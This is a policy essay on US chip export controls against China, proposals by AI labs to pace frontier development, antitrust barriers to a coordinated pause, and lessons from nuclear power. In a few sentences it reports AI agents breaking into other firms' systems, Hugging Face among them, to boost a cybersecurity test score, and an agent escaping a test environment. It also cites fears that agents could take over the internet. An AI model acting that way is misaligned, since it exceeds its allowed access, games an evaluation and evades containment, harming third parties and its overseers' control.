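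This shortage has limited China's total computing power. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that, among the large AI computing clusters it could identify, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and China about 15 percent. The controls explain only part of this gap, because American companies also spend far more. ABC News reports that five large technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, an average of more than $80 billion each. Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, had promised about $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

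Better evidence comes from Chinese companies that had money but couldn't get enough chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the export bans, not funding. In November 2025 Tencent said it would invest less that year than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. Neither company had much reason to exaggerate its difficulties to customers and investors.

The effect on China's AI models is harder to see. By Epoch AI's measure, the best Chinese models were on average about seven months behind the best American ones between 2023 and 2025. That gap is small considering the difference in computing power, but it is poor evidence that the controls failed, because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for part of that time and H20s for longer, and a chip remains useful for years. There is also no comparable measure of the gap before 2022. The controls could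 also affect how many people can use the best model more than they affect its quality, because serving millions of users takes a lot of chips.

China has meanwhile spent heavily on its own chip industry. In 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion. Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024. Much of this money went to foreign companies, for machines that the controls still allowed or that Chinese factories were stockpiling while they could still buy them.

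### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that by keeping out Nvidia, the United States gave Chinese chipmakers customers that subsidies could not. Castellano's *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (2026) makes this case to investors. A new chip needs customers who will put up with its faults and write software for it. Few Chinese companies would do so while they could buy from Nvidia, but now they have less choice. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, was more than 40 times higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, and according to James, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026.

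Supporters reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal the following year. The sales of Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, fit this view. They rose from about 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 15 billion in 2022 and 30 billion in 2024. Sales grew about 140 percent in the two years before the controls could have had much effect and 100 percent in the two years after. In absolute terms they grew faster after 2022, but they did not accelerate suddenly. The earlier growth may have been partly a response to American restrictions, since the United States had blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

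Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different parts of the supply chain. Banning finished AI chips sends customers to Huawei and Cambricon, while banning chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips those companies can make. This is the best argument for selling China some Nvidia chips while continuing to refuse it the machines. Chinese companies would keep using Nvidia's software, and Huawei would earn less to spend on research. The drawback is that China would get more computing power immediately.

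The effect of the controls also depends on how fast Chinese production grows. Suppose that without controls a country would get 110 units of computing power in the first year, 100 of them from imports, and that the total would grow by 20 percent a year. With controls it gets only the 10 units it makes itself, but its industry grows by 60 percent a year. In the tenth year, its annual supply would overtake what it would have had without controls. At 40 percent growth, this would happen in the seventeenth year. In both cases the controls would have sped up self-sufficiency, but the country would still have had a long shortage.

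Researchers could estimate how much the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency by measuring how much faster Chinese companies gained market share in restricted equipment than in similar unrestricted equipment. The comparison would be imperfect because U.S. officials chose to restrict the machines that are hardest to copy. Researchers could also use the number of working chips SMIC got from each silicon wafer to tell whether it was catching up or just accepting high costs. Chinese progress on high-bandwidth memory would be just as informative, because Huawei needs it.

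The most important evidence would be a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine in regular production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype. The official target was to make working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production. If China does it in five or six years, it will have benefited from knowing that the method works and from hiring former ASML engineers, but the controls will very likely have added to the urgency too.

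The H200 sales of 2026 could have shown whether Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's chips to domestic ones. ByteDance and Tencent evidently wanted the H200, which suggests that domestic chips weren't yet good or plentiful enough. But the Chinese government restricted the imports, so nobody learned how many they would have bought. Its decision also makes the effects of the controls harder to reverse, because the United States can't make China depend on American chips again just by allowing sales.

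## How these cases are used in the debate about slowing AI

The United States uses chip controls to slow China's AI industry, but in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on their own companies too. They want to set a slower pace together with their competitors, which antitrust law may forbid. Both sides of the debate cite earlier technologies. American nuclear power supports the claim that ordinary regulation can help hold an industry back for decades. But demand for new power plants was weakening when reactor orders collapsed, whereas demand for AI is growing fast. Some critics of a pause fear that progress would leap ahead when it ended, though a search for past examples found none.

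### What the companies proposed

In the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. One of the targets was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Employees acted first, when more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter in July about the pace of progress. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (progress on the most capable models), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

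Dario Amodei joined them in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons. The first was that AI had started to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which was making progress drastically faster. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. Amodei worried that a similar group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

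The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei's aim was to gain a year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, and he did not propose halting training.

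In November, Amodei (2026) discussed a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop more advanced AI first.

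On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

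The cap on German steel is the closest historical parallel to a limit that loosens over time. The Allies raised it mainly because the occupation was costing them too much. Companies that lose money at each AI limit will have a similar reason to raise it early, so it would help to agree in advance on the conditions for raising it and let someone outside the companies judge whether a company has met them.

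### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3 and racing each other at 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer to slow down together. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI companies to pause for six months. It collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

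A binding agreement would solve the problem, but antitrust law was written to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less. The better parallel is U.S. Steel's dinners, where Elbert Gary and his competitors agreed to hold prices steady. AI companies would be agreeing on capability instead of price, but customers could still end up with less than competition would give them. The suits against Bell, IBM and Xerox are less similar because the government was using antitrust law to weaken a dominant company.

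Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how American courts might treat an agreement between AI labs to pause. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output.

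Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the feared harm is much larger and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a company would still have to plan for years of litigation and for damages of three times the customers' losses. Federal approval wouldn't fully protect the company either, because states can bring their own cases.

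Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause similar models until somebody fixes the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal contract is much riskier. An intermediate version, in which every company signs separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also strong evidence of an agreement to restrain trade.

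About a week after Amodei's September essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating to slow AI in a way that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The public statements alone seem like weak evidence, since executives can praise each other's essays without having agreed to anything, but even a weak case is expensive to fight.

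Congress could remove most of the problem by passing a law requiring companies to stop at a specified level of capability. As Felstead says, obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The slowdown would then be ordinary regulation, like reactor licensing.

### Safety or moat-digging?

The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which would let them slow down together and would demand less of them than a binding law. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the Trump administration's reply. In business, a moat is anything that protects an established company from new competitors. Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

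Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the companies' sincerity because they are asking for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Those requests alone aren't very suspicious, since a company that really wanted a slowdown would probably make both, not knowing which it would get.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) gives a better reason for suspicion. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In his own essay, Amodei promises companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". However, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a test environment. According to Constantin, the company says this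 set it back against its competitors.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose the leading company's models score 100 and a competitor's score 80. If everyone must stop at 110, the competitor eventually catches up. If nobody may improve by more than 10 points a year, the leader is still 20 points ahead two years later. A regulator worried about entrenching the leader should therefore prefer a fixed limit, at least if new companies can reach it without the incumbents' permission. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a fixed limit, while Amodei's talk of limits on the rate of progress is closer to a yearly one. A company could also gain from a slowdown that makes everyone safer, so a selfish motive doesn't settle whether the proposal is good.

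*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request a ruse and instead proposes a way to structure safety talks between the companies until the federal government provides real leadership. Antitrust experts usually dislike exemptions too, because companies have often used safety as cover for collusion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, convened a panel for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most respondents opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. Several suggested the Justice Department's business review letters, which tell companies in advance whether the department would challenge a plan. One respondent objected to asking the agencies to weigh safety against competition, on the grounds that they have neither the authority nor the expertise.

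Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work without an exemption than the debate suggests. He is probably right about sharing test results and reporting incidents. His argument is less convincing for an agreement to delay products, the only one of these measures that would slow the industry.

### The argument from nuclear power

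The best-known historical argument for stopping AI comes from a 2023 AI Impacts essay by Jeffrey Heninger, which treats American nuclear power as a precedent. By then, several writers had argued that a long halt to AI would require a global police state.

1. Ordinary laws and institutions have stopped progress in several frightening technologies for decades.
2. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. If regulation crushes such a centre, it usually doesn't reappear in another country.
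3. AI is different from these technologies, but not so different that regulation is impossible.
4. Ordinary regulation could therefore stop AI for decades while the rest of society carries on as before.

The nuclear case only partly supports the first premise. New American reactors did almost disappear for decades without any police state. But slower growth in electricity demand and rising interest rates probably account for most of the collapse in orders, with regulation only part of the cause. AI companies, by contrast, have plenty of customers and are short of computing power. Rules that were enough to stop a struggling industry might do little to slow AI.

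Heninger's other examples vary in quality. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and nobody has tested a bigger bomb than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. Treaties and test bans probably explain some of this, although more accurate missiles also made giant bombs less useful. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret, which Heninger concedes is a problem for the argument. Nobody has cloned an army of effective soldiers, but it isn't clear that anyone able to do it seriously wanted to.

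The historical record supports the second premise less well. Research on pebble-bed reactors ended in Germany and resumed in China. Leadership in televisions and small copiers moved to Japan, and leadership in memory chips later moved from Japan to South Korea. Heninger could reply that most of these countries were copying or improving something that already existed, and the essay argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. It gives covid vaccines as an example: Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best research was still in the West.

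This distinction helps less with AI than it did in 2023. Chinese companies' models have recently been only months behind American ones, so a country that wanted to continue wouldn't have to start a new centre of innovation. A halt in the United States alone would resemble American limits on televisions more than a global end to the field.

### Would stopping AI need a police state?

Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, two of the writers Heninger was answering, worried that research would move to countries with weaker rules. They also worried that better methods would eventually let people build dangerous AI on a personal computer, which only a worldwide authority with enormous powers could prevent.

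Heninger replies that governments can already reach people and companies abroad. American prosecutors tried the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried in New York although he had moved his business to the Bahamas. Training a leading model also takes many chips, which are expensive and fairly easy to track. Events in 2026 partly support this. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another after officials became concerned about its capabilities. Neither step required a police state, but both were taken by American companies with known addresses. The government was also restricting the use of finished models, which is easier than finding out whether somebody is training a new one.

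The argument about personal computers depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model with some dangerous ability, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After five years, it would cost about $4 million, and a rule that initially applied to a handful of companies would have to cover thousands of universities, businesses and rich individuals. Heninger expects progress in methods to slow dramatically during a long halt, because investors and talented researchers would leave for other industries. If the cost fell by only 20 percent a year, it would still be about $330 million after five years, and the rule would remain fairly easy to enforce.

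Both positions are plausible because they concern halts of different lengths. A ban that people expect to last for decades would drive researchers away, but a two-year pause might not, since researchers would want to be ready when it ended.

Heninger and Barnett also disagree less about how long a halt could last than the phrase "police state" suggests. Most of Heninger's evidence is for halts of about 50 years. Barnett accepts that existing institutions might sustain a halt for 50 years by gradually tightening rules, but thinks a 1,000-year halt would require something much more drastic. Heninger doubts that even a police state would last 1,000 years, since each generation would have to persuade the next to keep it. Even 50 years looks optimistic for a deliberate ban, since Sweden and Italy both reversed their nuclear phase-outs sooner.

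People also disagree about what the world would be like without advanced AI. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but he also gave at least a 50 percent chance that a world without it would end within a century in death or something like Venezuela's decline. Heninger thinks the second figure is much too high. There was plenty of progress outside nuclear power in the four decades after Three Mile Island, and Heninger expects the same if AI development stops. This is a sensible answer to the fear of collapse, but a weaker one to people who think AI would cure diseases that would otherwise go uncured for a long time. They can accept that ordinary life would continue and still regard the loss as enormous.

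### Too valuable to stop?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI that could replace most human labour might raise economic growth about tenfold. They considered nine possible obstacles and thought one of them, regulation, was unlikely to prevent such growth, but they left the strength of the regulatory response as an important open question.

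The first argument for this view is the size of the gains. If two countries begin with equal economies, and one grows by 3 percent a year and the other by 30 percent, the second economy is about ten times as big as the first after a decade. Few governments would willingly fall that far behind. A restriction would therefore have to bind every capable country, even as the temptation to break it grew.

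That argument depends on governments reliably pursuing large economic gains, which they don't. The FCC spent years arguing over who should run mobile telephone service, which was worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Americans by the 1990s. Its future customers didn't know how much they would value it. Heninger makes the related point that officials don't know that advanced AI will pay off as promised, and have only been told so by people with something to sell. This was a strong reply in 2023, but it is weaker now that AI companies have large revenues and the beneficiaries include some of the richest and best-connected companies in the world. The mobile telephone example also shows only that a valuable technology can be delayed by a few years, and Heninger's argument needs more than that.

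Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a body powerful enough to control AI worldwide would itself be dangerous. He preferred more flexible and decentralised methods, including existing law and industry standards. Mark Jamison's warning about the 1956 decrees is similar in spirit, since officials who could not foresee how computing would develop wrote rules that lasted for decades.

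The German steel cap gives Thierer some support. It is the clearest case of central control over an entire industry, and the occupying powers gave it up within about six years even though they had armies in the country. But nuclear licensing is also central control, since the federal government has decided who may operate a reactor since the 1950s, and the main complaint is that it made electricity more expensive, not that it endangered democracy. Thierer's objection is therefore much stronger against a world authority that supervises computers everywhere than against a national agency that licenses a few very large training projects.

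### How AI compares with nuclear power

Several features determine whether a government could slow AI as easily as nuclear power.

| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Easier to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Very large and fixed | Very large for training, but a finished model can run in many places | Nuclear power |
| Suppliers | Reactor makers in several countries | Very few makers of the best chips and machines | AI |
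| Time before it earns money | Often a decade or more | Often months | Nuclear power |
| Copying | Somebody must build another plant | Somebody must copy a file and find chips to run it | Nuclear power |
| Military value | Limited for power plants | High | Nuclear power |
| Public fear | Strong after major accidents | No comparable disaster yet | Nuclear power |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas and renewables | Existing models and human workers | Unclear |

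AI is most vulnerable to being slowed through its chip supply, because ASML and a few other companies control essential stages of chipmaking. Governments never had such a convenient place to intervene in nuclear power. The largest new data centres are also hard to hide, since they can use as much electricity as a large reactor produces. The chip controls on China show that this leverage works for some years, but also gives the restricted country a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

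An agreed pause in training would be much easier for AI companies to survive than long delays were for nuclear utilities. A utility with a half-built reactor pays interest for years before it sells any electricity, so a regulator can ruin the project without ever refusing permission. An AI company can earn money from a model within months of training it. During a pause, it could use its chips to run its existing models for paying customers, and it would spend less on training. Keeping the chips in use matters because they lose value quickly. If $10 billion worth of chips lose a third of their value in a year, leaving them idle costs over $3 billion. Being able to survive a pause more easily makes AI companies more likely to accept one, and also more likely to resume at full speed when it ends.

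Military value probably matters most. Germany and Italy could close their nuclear power stations without weakening their armed forces. But the same AI model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in another country's computers, so restraining the civilian industry alone is much harder. The Defense Department twice argued against breaking up Bell, and succeeded the first time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits, also acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. An American president who slowed AI would need either confidence that China was slowing too or a lead big enough that it didn't matter if China wasn't.

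Public fear could change faster than anything else in the table. Three Mile Island turned opinion against reactors without killing anyone, and Germany reversed its nuclear policy within days of Fukushima. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and caused little economic damage, by Amodei's account, yet it persuaded the heads of two leading companies to talk about slowing down. But an accident has more effect when opponents are already organised, as they were in Germany in 2011. It can also push a country towards rules that address that accident but would not prevent a different one.

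It is harder to judge whether an AI slowdown would leave users with good substitutes. When utilities stopped ordering reactors, they could burn coal instead, and customers hardly noticed, so giving up nuclear power was politically easy. AI users would likewise keep the models they already have, which makes a slowdown easier to defend to voters than a ban on something they use every day. But companies hoping to automate work that current models can't do may have no good substitute for a better model.

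### What happens when a pause ends

A common objection to pausing AI is that it would create an overhang. During a pause on training better models, chips and methods would keep improving. When the pause ended, companies could use all these improvements at once, and models would suddenly become much more capable. This is one of the arguments in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), which favors gradual progress because it gives people more time to discover problems while they are still small.

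How big the jump would be depends on what the pause does to chips and methods. Suppose that, during a four-year pause, a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year and better methods make each unit of computing three times as useful each year. A company that spends the same amount on training afterwards gets

1.4⁴ × 3⁴ ≈ 311

times as much out of it. If the pause drives away investors and researchers, the yearly gains might be only 20 percent for computing and 30 percent for methods. The multiple is then 1.2⁴ × 1.3⁴ ≈ 5.9, which would be a modest step for an industry used to rapid growth.

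Even after the larger jump, models would be only about as capable as they would have been without the pause, and probably slightly less, because companies would have learned less from building intermediate models. The overhang would therefore make progress faster just before AI becomes dangerous, without making dangerous AI arrive earlier. Whether that is worse depends on how much safety researchers can learn from existing models during the pause. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from the weaker models of that time, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

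AI Impacts looked for historical cases of overhang in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), another essay by Heninger, and found none. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because very few technologies have stopped worldwide and then started again while their main ingredients kept improving. There were therefore few chances to see an overhang, even if it is the normal result.

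American nuclear power did not advance rapidly after its long pause, since the Vogtle reactors were finished years late and far over budget. But reactors depended on experienced builders and specialised factories, many of which disappeared once orders stopped. A pause in AI training would not stop chip orders in the same way, because people would still buy chips to run existing models and for many other purposes.

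The American mobile telephone is a closer match, since microprocessors improved rapidly while the FCC deliberated. There was no obvious leap when commercial service opened. It used much the same kind of network that Bell had already tested in Chicago, and it grew slowly at first. The better electronics helped mostly by making handsets cheaper over the following decade, which they would have done anyway. However, the telephone companies had to build the networks and sign up customers one at a time, whereas an AI company with enough chips could use several years of improvements in its first training run after the pause and offer the result to all its customers almost immediately.

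This objection is much weaker against a slowdown than against a complete stop. If companies may still train somewhat better models every year, they use improvements in chips and methods as they arrive, so fewer accumulate. A government could also loosen the limits in stages instead of lifting them all at once. But companies would then have to keep obeying the remaining limits when they had the most to gain from breaking them, because the better chips and methods would already be available.
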